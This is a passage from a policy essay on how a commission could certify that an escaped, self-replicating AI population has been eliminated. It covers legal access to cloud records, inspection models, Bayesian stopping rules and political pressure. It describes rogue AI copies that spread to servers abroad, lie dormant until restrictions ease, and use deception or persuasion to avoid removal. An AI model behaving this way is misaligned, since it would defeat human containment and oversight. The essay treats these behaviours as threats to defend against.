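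A certifying body needs a formal right of access to records and should not rely on employees to supply them. OpenAI fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, and Information Age cites reports that they had shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. A law creating the body should also protect staff who bring it records, so that they can help it reach a correct declaration without risking their careers.

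### What the law allows

US law protects customers' data mainly through the Stored Communications Act of 1986. With a subpoena, investigators can get a customer's name, connection times and payment details. For other account records, they need a court order supported by specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. To read files or messages, they generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime.

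These rules suit a hunt for known copies but work poorly for certification, because a certifying body has to search places where it has no reason to suspect anything. A judge could not find probable cause for the great majority of accounts that a negative finding has to cover. Subpoena power like that in Senator Markey's bill would not be enough either, since a subpoena would not normally reach customers' files at a cloud company. Congress would need to create a separate power for certification, limited to automatic searches for a named population.

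Courts have sometimes allowed routine inspections without probable cause, subject to conditions. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A certification law would be safer from a similar challenge if cloud companies could ask a judge to review a search before running it, as long as the judge ruled within a day or two.

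Under existing law, a government agency could require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, starting from the first hour. The agency could renew the request for another 90 days, and it would not need a judge's approval. Agencies normally name particular accounts, though, and a request to preserve everything might not survive a legal challenge.

Bills and guidance pending in late 2026 would improve the records but not give anyone new access to them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would have NIST write standards for tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and for a continuous inventory of the agents each organisation runs. Most organisations could ignore the standards, but federal contractors bidding for new work would face pressure to meet them.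 NIST also plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents. Participants at its May workshop said responders need to see into deployed systems and know which vendor is responsible for what, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets public bodies demand data from companies when they need it to respond to a public emergency, even if no crime has been committed. The act counts a major cybersecurity incident as an emergency, and a company has five working days to refuse or ask for changes. But the act was not written for certification, and a company could argue that the emergency ended when the last known copy was gone, which is when certification begins. A separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, lets national authorities inspect cloud companies on site, but some member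 states were late in putting it into national law.

In criminal cases, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets a prosecutor in one member state order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. It applies from 18 August 2026. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US companies to produce data wherever they store it, and allows agreements under which foreign investigators can request data directly from US providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Other governments mostly depend on formal requests from one state to another, and in 2013 a panel advising President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer them.

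A certifying body could avoid most of these delays if customers' data never crossed a border. Each national panel would run the same search under its own country's law and send the commission only the results, with enough detail about any hit for a panel in another country to follow it up.

### The IAEA's Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking only the material that Iraq had declared. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Its main provisions are:

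- **Declarations.** The country describes its nuclear fuel research, its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site and its exports of specialised equipment, and it updates most of this every year.
- **Short-notice access.** Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. If they have a question about a place, they normally give the country a chance to explain before they go.
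- **Sampling.** Inspectors can wipe surfaces and send the samples to laboratories, which look for traces of nuclear material.
- **Confidentiality.** The country can restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, but not so far that they cannot do their job. The agency has to protect what it learns.

A cloud company's declaration would list its data centres, the processors in each, the logs it keeps, and the parts of its system that it cannot see into. The company would file it in advance, so that investigators would already know what to ask for in an outbreak. For sampling, inspectors would choose servers at random and examine them, which would catch what billing records miss.

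In Palisade's experiment, copies reached servers in four countries in under three hours, so 24 hours' notice would be far too long if the records could still change in that time. The company should have to freeze its logs as soon as it receives a notice, and the inspectors could then arrive a day later without losing much evidence.

Sampling carries over less well. Uranium particles can cling to a surface for years after a clean-up, but a rogue copy on a rented server may leave no trace once the cloud company has wiped the disk and passed it to another customer. Nuclear plants are also fewer and harder to hide than computers.

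Countries can also withdraw access they granted voluntarily. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol to its nuclear safeguards agreement in February 2021, and inspectors lost the access the protocol had given them. A cloud company would have a stronger reason to keep its records open if doing so were the quickest way to get containment lifted from its network.

### Handing over, searching in place or visiting

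Investigators can take a copy of the data, have the holder search it, or inspect it on site. With a copy, they can run new searches as they learn more, without asking the holder again. But sending OpenAI's 50 petabytes over a ten-gigabit connection would take about 15 months. A central store of everybody's logs would also be an attractive target for spies, criminals and perhaps the rogue population itself.

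Searching in place avoids both problems. The commission writes the search, the company runs it on its own systems, and only the hits come out. Federal agencies already work roughly this way under the May memorandum, which lets them leave logs where they are as long as security staff can reach them. OpenAI offers business customers a stricter version that runs automated checks on data the customer keeps and encrypts. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. This shows that the technique works, but a certifying body could not judge a hit by its category alone and would need the right to examine the hit itself.

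Because the company runs the search, it could leave out a store of old logs, by mistake or deliberately, and the result would look the same as a clean result from a complete search. Observers from the commission should therefore watch the search run and compare the amount of data it covered with the amount the company declared. They could also add harmless test records, without telling the company where, to see whether the search finds them.

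Visits are the only way to look at live servers and question the engineers who run them. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that a team can learn a lot in person but needs a long time to do it, and there would not be enough specialists to spend weeks at every company. The body could sensibly search records in place everywhere, copy only the records around each hit, and visit a random sample of companies plus any whose results disagree with someone else's records. It would then use the share of each network covered in these ways in estimating how likely the search was to have missed something.

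Privacy campaigners would object that millions of innocent customers would have their data searched, and that a government could later use a tool built to find rogue AI to look for anything it disliked. This is a strong objection. An automatic search that returns only files matching a model's structure is less intrusive than a person reading messages, but the same infrastructure could search for banned books. The law should tie every search to a named AI population, forbid any other use of the results, and end the search power when the commission issues or refuses a declaration. The commission could also publish the number of accounts whose records its staff opened.

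Privacy protections can also prevent investigators from tracing records to accounts. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites. It could not tell the users because it had anonymised the images before using them in training and could no longer match them to accounts, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. A compromise would be to give a separate organisation the key that links anonymous records to accounts, and to release a link only for a confirmed hit.

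Companies would worry more about trade secrets. Logs can reveal how a developer trains its models, who a cloud company's biggest customers are and how much spare capacity it has. Searching in place deals with most of this. For visits, the Additional Protocol's rule is a reasonable guide. A company may cover up whatever inspectors do not need to see, and the commission decides what they need. The commission should keep the exact terms of its searches secret until the declaration, because they show how investigators recognise a copy. It should publish them with the declaration so that outsiders can check the work.

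### Governments that refuse

Some governments would not let an outside commission search their networks under any rules. For those networks, the body would have only evidence visible from outside, such as traffic arriving in countries that cooperate, machines that respond to a scan, and reports from security companies whose software runs on local computers. As in the Asymmetric study, such evidence can show that copies are present but can almost never show that none are.

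Treaties offer little help. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, provides for sharing electronic evidence, and Russia and China both signed it. But it takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it, and it was designed for criminal cases. A government that refused foreign inspectors might still agree to run the commission's search itself and send it the results. The commission could publish those results as the government's statement, without adding its own conclusion.

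The cooperating countries could also keep restrictions on traffic to and from a closed network after lifting them elsewhere. This would protect them somewhat and give the refusing government a reason to reconsider. But much of the harm would fall on people and businesses in that country who had no say in the refusal, and a government that already limits its citizens' access to the foreign internet might not mind.

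## Deciding how much evidence is enough

After the response team shuts down the last copy it knows about, clean searches could mean either that the population is gone or that the searches are missing surviving copies. The certifying body has to decide how many clean results justify a declaration. Landcare Research's *Knowing when to walk away*, advice for people who run pest eradications, bases the answer on how confident they were of success before they started checking, how hard they then looked, and how confident they want to be. Disease campaigns have mostly used a simpler test, a fixed waiting period without cases.

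### Waiting periods for diseases

The WHO declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest incubation period of 21 days. The WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014) adds that the days count only while health workers are actively looking for cases and laboratories can diagnose them, because otherwise a chain of infections could continue unseen.

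Even with that condition, the rule failed in Liberia. The WHO declared the country free of Ebola in May 2015, but the virus had returned twice by November, according to its *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016). The World Economic Forum's *What you need to know about the world's worst-ever Ebola outbreak* (2016) reports that medical experts blamed sexual contact for the new cases. Ebola can survive in semen for longer than 21 days, and the waiting period did not allow for how long it can last there. When the WHO declared another Liberian outbreak over in June 2016, its *End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia* (2016) announced that 90 days of heightened surveillance would follow.

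A country must show three years without a case of Guinea worm. The worm takes about a year to emerge from the person it infects, so three years covers about three generations. Polio also requires three years without a case, but because most people who catch it never become paralysed, so the virus can pass through many people between one visible case and the next. Modelling suggested that a perfect surveillance system would detect any remaining transmission within three to four years, with about 95% confidence. Real systems are imperfect, so certifiers also check whether a country is finding paralysis from other causes. If its doctors examine fewer than one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, they would probably miss polio too.

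### Why silence says less about dormant copies

A dormant copy has no maximum incubation period. It could restart itself after an hour or after three years, and the file does not decay in the meantime. *Environments for killing AIs*, a 2013 forum post, made the same point years before a rogue AI population was practically possible.

Weeds are a closer parallel than diseases, because their seeds can lie in the soil for years. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) call certainty that an invasive species is gone "fanciful", because searchers miss plants and seeds persist. Managers commonly wait three to five years after the last sighting of a weed before declaring it eradicated. Ecologists can bury seeds and see how long they stay alive, but no experiment could find the longest time that software able to restart on any date might stay dormant.

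Some hiding places last only a limited time. A copy on a rented server lasts only while someone pays for the account, and a replicator that uses stolen accounts stops working when the owners change their passwords. The body could rule out these hiding places by waiting until the limit has passed, but it could not rule out a hacked server this way if the owner keeps paying the bill.

Waiting also helps when survivors multiply, because a larger population is easier to find. Suppose a search has a 2% chance of finding any given copy. If a single survivor doubled every month, there would be 32 copies after five months, and the search would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one. If the survivor had not copied itself, waiting would have left the chance at 2%.

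After poisoning the rats on an island, managers usually wait two years before claiming success. They may not need to wait that long if they measure how well their searches detect rats. Researchers did this on Isabel Island in Mexico before aircraft dropped the bait. After two surveys found no rats, they used those measurements to calculate a more than 99% chance that the eradication had succeeded.

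### Counting clean searches

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, lets the body count searches instead of days. Let p be the probability, before any checking, that a population persists. Let s be the sensitivity of one search, meaning the probability that it finds a population that exists. After n clean searches in a row, the probability P that the population persists is:

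P = p(1 − s)ⁿ / [p(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − p]

There are two ways to get n clean results. The population may persist and every search may have missed it, which has probability p(1 − s)ⁿ, where p is the probability before any search that the population persists and s is the chance that a single search would detect it. Or the population may be gone, which has probability 1 − p, and then every search will be clean. P, the probability that the population persists after n clean searches, is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. The formula assumes no false alarms, so investigators would have to trace every hit to another source, such as a student lawfully running Heron, before counting a search as clean.

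The following numbers are invented. If the population starts with a 50% chance of having survived (p = 0.5) and each search has a 30% chance of finding survivors if there are any (s = 0.3), the probability that the population persists falls to 2.7% after 10 clean searches and 0.7% after 14. The table gives the number of clean searches needed to bring this probability below 1% from other starting points.

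| Initial probability that a population persists | Sensitivity 10% | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31 | 9 | 4 |
| 50% | 44 | 13 | 6 |
| 90% | 65 | 20 | 8 |

Making each search more sensitive reduces the number of searches needed more than starting from a more optimistic estimate does. If the initial probability (p) that the population survives is 50%, doubling the sensitivity from 30% to 60% cuts the number of searches from 13 to 6. Keeping the sensitivity at 30% but persuading everyone that the initial probability was 20% would cut it only to 9.

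The initial probability is also harder to defend. Ecologists can look at past campaigns. One international database lists more than 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive species from islands, of which 1,081 succeeded. No such record exists for rogue AI, but p should still depend on the quality of the hunt. A team that had closed every stolen account and fixed the flaw that the copies used to spread should be given a lower p than a team that had only shut down copies as it found them.

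The hunt's own records can provide a better estimate of how many targets remain. Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, used the number of cats trappers caught and the effort they spent to estimate how many were left. Hunters had removed 57 cats by April 2010, and the model gave a 95% chance that between one and four remained. Hunters removed two more that June. If a response team working at a constant pace shut down 400 copies in one week, then 200, 100 and 50 in the next three, a similar calculation would suggest that about 50 were left. That estimate would be too low if the survivors were still copying themselves or were harder to find than the copies already caught.

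The body must also state which population size s refers to. A search that would almost certainly detect a population of a thousand copies might miss a single copy nine times out of ten. One copy could restart the population, so a finding of elimination must use the sensitivity for a single copy. A finding of suppression could use the sensitivity for a population at the stated threshold, where high sensitivity is much easier to achieve.

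The body will be less sure that a group of networks is clean than that any one of them is. Suppose it were 95% sure about each of the 38 cloud companies in the Heron example. If errors were independent, the probability that all 38 were clean would be only about 14%, and the body would need to be about 99.9% sure about each company to be 95% sure about the whole group. The 14% figure is probably too low, because one thorough hunt would clear many companies at once, so the errors would not be independent. But the commission should still calculate the joint figure before it signs a conclusion about all of them.

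### Places that no search reaches

The formula also assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the population. A company that runs the same search on the same logs fourteen times will miss the same things each time. Some places may be inaccessible to every search, such as networks in countries that refuse access.

Suppose a fifth of the initial 50% chance of survival lies in places like these. The chance that a population survives where nobody can look is then 10%, the chance that it survives somewhere searchable is 40%, and the chance that it is gone is 50%. Fourteen clean searches reduce the 40% to about 0.3% but leave the 10% unchanged. The updated chance of survival is therefore 10.3 / (10.3 + 50), or about 17%, compared with 0.7% if the searches could reach everywhere.

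More searches of the same kind would barely help, because the figure can never fall below 16.7%. Clean searches make survival in the unsearched places look more likely than it did at the start, because they rule out most of the other places where the population could have been. The commission therefore needs to estimate both coverage, which is the share of possible hiding places that its searches examine, and how well the searches examine them. Each hiding place counts in proportion to how likely the population is to use it, so a thousand office printers matter less than one unmonitored cluster of graphics processors.

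### When another search is not worth its cost

Regan and colleagues criticise declaring eradication at an arbitrary threshold, such as a 1% or 5% chance that the species is still there. They propose an economic rule under which managers stop looking when the expected cost of another survey outweighs its expected benefit, which is a lower risk of stopping too soon and letting the species escape and do damage. They applied this rule to the campaign against the weed *Helenium amarum* and found that its managers had been cautious about when to stop.

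The economic rule can require more or less certainty than a 95% threshold. In *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues applied it to foxes on Phillip Island in Australia, where an estimated 11 foxes remained in June 2012 and threatened a colony of little penguins. Controlling the foxes cost about AU$160,000 a year. A premature declaration would cost an estimated AU$960,000, the price of repeating six years of work. On those figures, it was best to declare success after three years without detecting a fox, when the probability of eradication was 69%. Waiting for 95% would have taken nine years.

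That estimate of the cost of a mistake does not include penguin deaths, so Rout and colleagues also tried higher figures. At 100 times the yearly cost, the best wait rose to as long as nine years. They also counted the campaign as successful if no more than one fox was left, which is reasonable for an animal that needs a mate to reproduce, but a single copy of an AI would not need one.

On San Nicolas Island, minimising the expected total cost required more searching than the usual confidence threshold. Searching for signs of cats cost about $76 a kilometre, while wrongly declaring the cats gone would have meant repeating the whole eradication for about $1.4 million. Ramsey and colleagues calculated that 45 kilometres of searching without finding any sign would give 95% confidence and 55 kilometres would give 99%, but that searching 75 kilometres would be cheapest overall. The managers searched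 270 kilometres.

For a rogue AI population, the rule can be simplified to a comparison. One more search finds a surviving population with probability P × s. If it does, the response team can remove the population before it does further damage. The body should stop searching when

P × s × (damage averted) < cost of one search

If a search has the same invented sensitivity of 30% and costs $50 million, and there is $20 billion of damage to avert, the search's cost equals the damage it is expected to avert when P, the probability that the population survives, is about 0.8%. If P starts at 50%, the body would stop after the fourteenth clean search, when P reaches 0.7%. Each clean search lowers P and makes the next one worth less, so the body only has to weigh the cost and benefit of one more search at a time.

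Nobody could estimate the damage from a surviving population very accurately, but the number of clean searches required does not depend on it very strongly. The body would stop after 20 clean searches instead of 14 if the damage were $200 billion, and after 7 if it were $2 billion.

The cost of containment also affects how many clean searches are enough. Suppose restrictions must stay in force during each search and cost the public $200 million in that time. One more search then costs $250 million, and the rule gives 9 clean searches, with P at about 3.9%. That would be a reason to ease the restrictions and keep searching. The body should decide separately when restrictions have become too costly and when searches have. Easing a restriction could give survivors more room to spread, so the damage estimate should include that risk.

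The rule can also lead the body to stop searching when it would be wrong to declare elimination. In the example with places that no search reaches, the chance that a population survives somewhere searchable falls to about 0.6% after 13 clean searches. A fourteenth search would cost $50 million and be worth less than $40 million, so the body should stop. It should not declare elimination, though, because the total probability of survival is still about 17%.

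The money would be better spent getting into the unsearched places. If the body could search them with the same 30% sensitivity, the first search there would be worth about $1 billion. It might gain access by paying a small provider to keep better logs, or by giving a reluctant government a reason to run the search itself. If that failed, the body should report that it had finished searching everything it could reach and that there was about a one-in-six chance that the population survived elsewhere.

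### Measuring sensitivity with planted test copies

All of these calculations use s, and guessing its value would make the results look more exact than they are. Some New Zealand agencies measure s in the field. The Department of Conservation's *Detection probabilities for possum scat detection dogs* describes tests of two dogs that sniff out possum droppings, done to find how much searching would give an 80%, 90% or 95% chance of detection. The researchers chose areas where possums were already scarce, because a search that works well in a crowded forest may do badly when only a few animals are left. They also tested whether the weather mattered and whether one dog was better than the other.

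New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries compared ways of finding wallabies and found that ground cameras and hunters with dogs were most likely to detect them. Hunters would struggle to cover 10,000 hectares or more, so helicopters with thermal cameras would be important over areas that large. A certifying body would face a similar choice between specialists who visit a data centre and automatic searches that cover every company, and it would need to measure s separately for each.

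The campaign against the painted apple moth in Auckland is the closest parallel to a test of searches for rogue AIs. Workers released sterile moths, which cannot breed, and counted how many turned up in the traps. The share they recaptured showed how well the traps caught moths. *Estimating the probability of eradication of painted apple moth from Auckland* concluded that a wild population was extremely unlikely to have survived near the main trapping areas beyond mid-January 2004. Where there were fewer traps, there was a significant chance that a small population had gone undetected until then. A moth caught in suburban Mt Eden that month was plausibly a sign of one.

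A certifying body could plant harmless test copies in the same way. The commission's secretariat would build files with the same list of layers and the same harness code as members of the population, so that they looked the same to a search. The files would contain random numbers instead of working weights and have no means of copying themselves or contacting other machines. Some would run dummy calculations so that their processor use resembled a working model's. With the owners' consent, the secretariat would place the files at random on cloud accounts, company servers and home devices, without telling the searchers where they were. The share the searchers found would be an estimate of s.

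Planting test records in a company's logs shows only whether its search read those logs properly. Planting a test copy of the AI also shows whether a real copy would have left a record to find. Polio certifiers get a similar check without planting anything, because paralysis with other causes occurs everywhere. The secretariat would have to keep an exact list of its test copies and remove every one afterwards, since a forgotten one could later be mistaken for a survivor.

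The estimate would have a wide margin of error. If the secretariat planted 50 test copies and the searchers found 15, the best estimate of s would be 30%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. At 18%, 14 clean searches would leave a 6% chance of survival, rather than the 0.7% expected at 30%. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* faults two earlier studies, one of them by Regan and colleagues, for leaving this kind of uncertainty out of their calculations. The certifying body should use the low end of the range when deciding whether to declare a population eliminated.

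A larger sample would narrow the range but would not fix a more serious problem. Real survivors may be harder to find than test copies because hunts remove the easy targets first. Rout and colleagues warn that their estimate may be optimistic for this reason, since years of baiting and trapping leave behind the foxes that avoid baits and traps, though staff also get better at their work. If searches found 30% of the test copies but only 10% of the real ones, 14 clean searches would leave a 19% chance of survival, while the calculation based on test copies would give 0.7%.

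Unlike a virus, a rogue AI population might change its behaviour because someone is looking for it, so test copies may be a poorer guide to it than sterile moths are to wild ones. The secretariat should model its test copies on the last members that the response team caught, since these had lasted longest. It should also repeat the calculation with a much lower sensitivity than the test gave and publish both results. The evidence is not yet enough for a declaration if the conclusion depends on survivors being as easy to find as the test copies.

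### A graded scale of findings

If the body could say only "eliminated" or "not eliminated", it would have to describe a 17% chance and a 90% chance the same way. A graded scale would let officials ease some restrictions before they could justify ending all of them.

| Finding | What the evidence must show | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| No conclusion | The body had no access, or too little to run a useful search | Keeping restrictions on traffic to and from the network |
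| No indication | Clean searches, but no good measurement of their sensitivity, or large places left unsearched | Repairs, and limited service under close monitoring |
| Suppressed | At least a 95% chance that fewer than a stated number of copies remain | Replacing broad restrictions with narrower ones |
| Probably eliminated | Less than a 5% chance that any member survives, counting the unsearched places | Lifting the costliest restrictions one at a time while searches continue |
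| Eliminated | Less than a 1% chance, counting the unsearched places, at the low end of the measured sensitivity and also if survivors are harder to find than test copies | A formal declaration and an end to the restrictions, followed by a period of heightened monitoring |

The 5% and 1% lines are open to Regan and colleagues' objection that such thresholds are arbitrary. A fixed line is still useful to officials who have to act on the finding, and the commission could use the cost calculation to choose it. If the likely damage were far above $20 billion, 1% would be too lenient. The commission should set the lines before any outbreak and publish its estimate of P with every finding so that readers can apply a stricter line. It should state separately whether it is still searching, because it could reasonably stop at any grade.

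The Heron declaration would contain several grades. The 38 cloud companies could receive "eliminated" if the joint calculation supported it. The home internet providers, where investigators had checked only the devices they already knew about, would receive "no indication", and the networks that refused access would receive "no conclusion". The commission could not average these grades, and would have to answer "no conclusion" if a government asked for a single grade for the whole world.

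## Resisting pressure to declare too early or never

A finding of "probably eliminated" would satisfy few of the people affected by an outbreak. Some would want a full declaration the same day, whatever the chance that copies survived. Others would benefit if the commission never issued one.

### Who gains from each error

| Group | Error that helps it | What it gains | How it could press the commission |
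|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the escaped model | Too early | It can sell the model again and settle lawsuits while the damage looks finite | Announcing its own all-clear first |
| Firms that containment hurts | Too early | Sales resume | Complaining to ministers, or cooperating more slowly with searches |
| Government facing voters | Too early | It can campaign on a victory | Appointments, budgets and private phone calls |
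| Agencies with emergency powers or extra money | Never | They keep both | Treating every odd signal as a possible survivor |
| Security vendors | Never | Customers keep paying for protection | Publishing alarming reports |
| Rivals of the developer | Never | Customers stay away from its models | Publicising doubts about the searches |

These interests can change during an outbreak. A large cloud company that already verifies its customers might come to favor identity checks, because smaller competitors would struggle to afford them. A government that fears blame for a second outbreak might prefer to delay the declaration until after an election.

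A group that would benefit from a particular answer can still supply good evidence. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a detailed account of how the Emotet botnet returned in 2021, and its summary names the company's products that protect against Emotet. A commission would need reports like this, but it should ask vendors for the underlying samples and traffic records and make its own assessment.

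Gruetzemacher warns that copies still operating under containment might use persuasion or deception to avoid removal. The commission should therefore disregard petitions and open letters unless it can confirm that real people signed them.

### Why the commission itself leans towards never

Commissioners with no money at stake would still have a reason to delay. If they declared elimination and the population returned, everyone would know when they made the mistake, whom it harmed and who signed the declaration. Waiting too long also harms people, perhaps millions of them, such as a patient whose home monitor cannot send readings to the hospital. But nobody can prove which weeks of waiting were unnecessary, and each further clean search makes the caution look wise.

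Waiting too long can be expensive, as the invented figures used earlier for the stopping rule show. On those figures, 13 clean searches bring the chance of survival to just under 1%. A nervous commission might insist on 0.1%, which takes 20. Each search costs $250 million, including $200 million for the restrictions, so the seven extra searches cost $1.75 billion. They reduce the chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points, which is worth about $175 million if a surviving population would do $20 billion of damage. The extra searches would be worth their cost only if the damage were at least about $200 billion.

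### Liberia and Emotet

The first declaration that Liberia was free of Ebola turned out to be premature, though there is no sign that anyone rushed it. The last confirmed patient died on 27 March 2015, and the WHO waited the required 42 days after the burial before declaring the country free of transmission on 9 May. The British travel-health service fitfortravel's *Ebola Virus Disease in Liberia (Outbreak Declared Over)* (2015) reports that all 332 of the patient's contacts stayed free of symptoms, and that laboratories tested about 300 samples a week in April without finding the virus.

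Liberians had good reason to want the epidemic over. Medical Xpress' *Liberia announces return of Ebola* (2015), an AFP report, describes closed schools, a collapsed economy and the deaths of 192 health workers. According to the report, news of the virus's return came a day after the government announced that the UN secretary-general had congratulated the president on ridding the country of Ebola. Laboratories had found the new case on 29 June, about seven weeks after Liberia was declared free of the virus.

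Six people caught the virus that summer, and two died. The WHO had kept up heightened surveillance after the declaration, with about 80 blood samples and swabs a day, which found the first new case and probably helped keep the outbreak small. When the WHO declared Liberia free again on 3 September, the celebrations in Monrovia were "muted", according to Medical Xpress' *Liberia declared free of Ebola spread* (2015). The virus returned twice more, and Africanews (2016) reported the country's fourth declaration in June 2016.

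The authorities who hunted the Emotet botnet celebrated too soon. Criminals used Emotet to break into computers and sold the access to other criminals. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over its several hundred servers and redirected infected machines to police-controlled servers. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint press release with Europol, accurately described Emotet as "disrupted". But Europol also tweeted "Bye-bye botnets", as DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports, and journalists quoted the tweet when Emotet came back.

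On 25 April 2021, police went beyond disrupting Emotet and removed it from infected computers through a mass uninstall. It reappeared in mid-November because another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on machines that TrickBot already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Microsoft claimed to have taken down TrickBot in October 2020, but it was active again by July 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Emotet botnet, ‘the world’s most dangerous malware,’ has returned from the dead* (2021).

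A rogue population would not have people behind it who wanted it back, as Emotet did, but a criminal botnet that happened to carry copies of the AI, or a second rogue population, could still reinstall it the way TrickBot reinstalled Emotet. The commission should therefore check what other malicious software was on the machines where the response team found copies. A long silence would not have been a reliable sign that Emotet was gone either. Sophos' *Emotet malware the report of my death was an exaggeration* notes that the gang had gone quiet in February 2020 and returned that July.

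### Emergencies that outlast their causes

The US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to prevent the error of never declaring an emergency over. A Senate committee had begun studying the effects of ending the only national emergency it knew of, which President Truman had declared in 1950. It found three more still in force, including one over a post office strike. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and every six months each house of Congress must "meet to consider a vote" on ending it. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with the problem.

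In November 1979 President Carter declared an emergency over Iran, ten days after students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025) gives the official reason, that relations are not yet normal and the United States is still carrying out agreements dated 19 January 1981. According to Lawfare's *Emergencies Without End*, a more practical reason is that many US sanctions on Iran depend on this emergency and a second one from 1995.

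Congress has rarely used its power to review national emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, under a chairman who had helped design the act. It lists no public record of another such meeting until 2005–06. Members have submitted 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one has become law. The act sets deadlines for these resolutions but provides no way to enforce them.

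Presidents can also get around the expiry date by declaring a new emergency. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records that an emergency protecting Russian uranium property expired in June 2013. The president had declared a new one to protect the same property a year earlier.

Some of these sanctions may deserve to continue, but the long list of emergencies shows that officials find new uses for powers they already have. Identity checks on cloud rentals would still help police catch card thieves and spammers after the last rogue copy was gone.

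### Publishing the criteria first

If the commission published its 1% threshold in a quiet year, a minister could not argue for 5% in the middle of an outbreak without everyone noticing. Publication would also limit delay, because commissioners would have to explain why they had not declared elimination once the evidence met the threshold.

Criteria published in advance can still be incomplete. Liberia fully met the WHO's 42-day rule for declaring an Ebola outbreak over, but the rule did not account for the virus surviving in semen. A commission that learned something similar about rogue copies would have to change its criteria during the outbreak, which would give lobbyists another chance to influence them. It should publish the reason for any change and report its results under both the old and new criteria until the case closes.

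A rogue AI could read the criteria too. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI that leaves behind a program to follow the news and restart it once restrictions ease. A dormant copy could easily outlast a fixed waiting period. Waiting would be less effective against a criterion based on how sensitive the searches are, particularly if the exact search terms stay secret until the declaration. Governments should also ease restrictions in steps and repeat the searches after each one, when a dormant copy would be most likely to restart.

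### Forcing votes on fixed dates

The WHO's emergency committees are often cited as a model for regular decisions, although they only advise and the director-general decides. The pressure to decide comes from an expiry date. The American Society of International Law's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. The COVID-19 committee met 15 times in a little over three years. After the last meeting, in May 2023, the emergency ended and the director-general replaced the temporary recommendations with standing ones for long-term management. He set an end date for these too, although the regulations did not require one.

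A law creating a certifying body could require it to vote every two weeks on the grade of each network. The law should explicitly require a vote, because Congress, which is required only to "meet to consider a vote" on national emergencies, has neither met nor voted. A 2023 bill to require votes on those emergencies, summarised in Legilist's *HR 868* (2023), got no further than its introduction.

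Fixed dates have drawbacks. Lobbyists would concentrate on the days before each vote, and investors would treat every vote as a possible end to the restrictions. The commission would not have to give a bad answer when the evidence is thin, because it could vote for "no indication". Regular meetings also don't guarantee that an emergency will end. The WHO's polio committee held its forty-fourth meeting in 2026, though its members may have been right each time not to recommend ending the emergency, since polio still circulates.

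The law must also specify what happens if no vote takes place. If restrictions lapsed automatically, a few commissioners could end containment by not attending, but if they continued automatically, commissioners who feared blame could avoid a decision forever. A reasonable compromise is to extend the restrictions for one more two-week period, after which the government must renew them in its own name or let them end.

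### Dissents and terms of office

Published dissents would make it harder for a government to present a divided commission as unanimous. They would also keep the public from blaming members who had opposed prolonging the restrictions. But people might stop cooperating with a search if they knew that three of nine commissioners considered it pointless, and the developer's lawyers would quote whichever side helped their case.

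Commissioners could also protect themselves by voting against every declaration, knowing that the majority would carry it, and then claiming foresight if the population returned. To discourage this, each member should publish an estimate of the probability that the population has survived along with their vote. A member who opposed "probably eliminated" would have to put that probability at 5% or more and explain why.

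The single fixed terms proposed earlier remove the pressure to win reappointment but not the fear of blame. They also let a government wait for an awkward member's term to end, or let a member stall until the decision falls to a successor. Members should therefore stay on any case still open when their term ends until the commission closes it, for up to two more years. The ban on working for AI developers and cloud companies after leaving should also cover security vendors, which gain when a declaration is delayed.

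### Estimating the cost of delay

Every two weeks, a national audit office could publish an estimate of what the restrictions have cost so far. This would make the cost of waiting as clear to commissioners as the bad press they would expect after declaring elimination too early.

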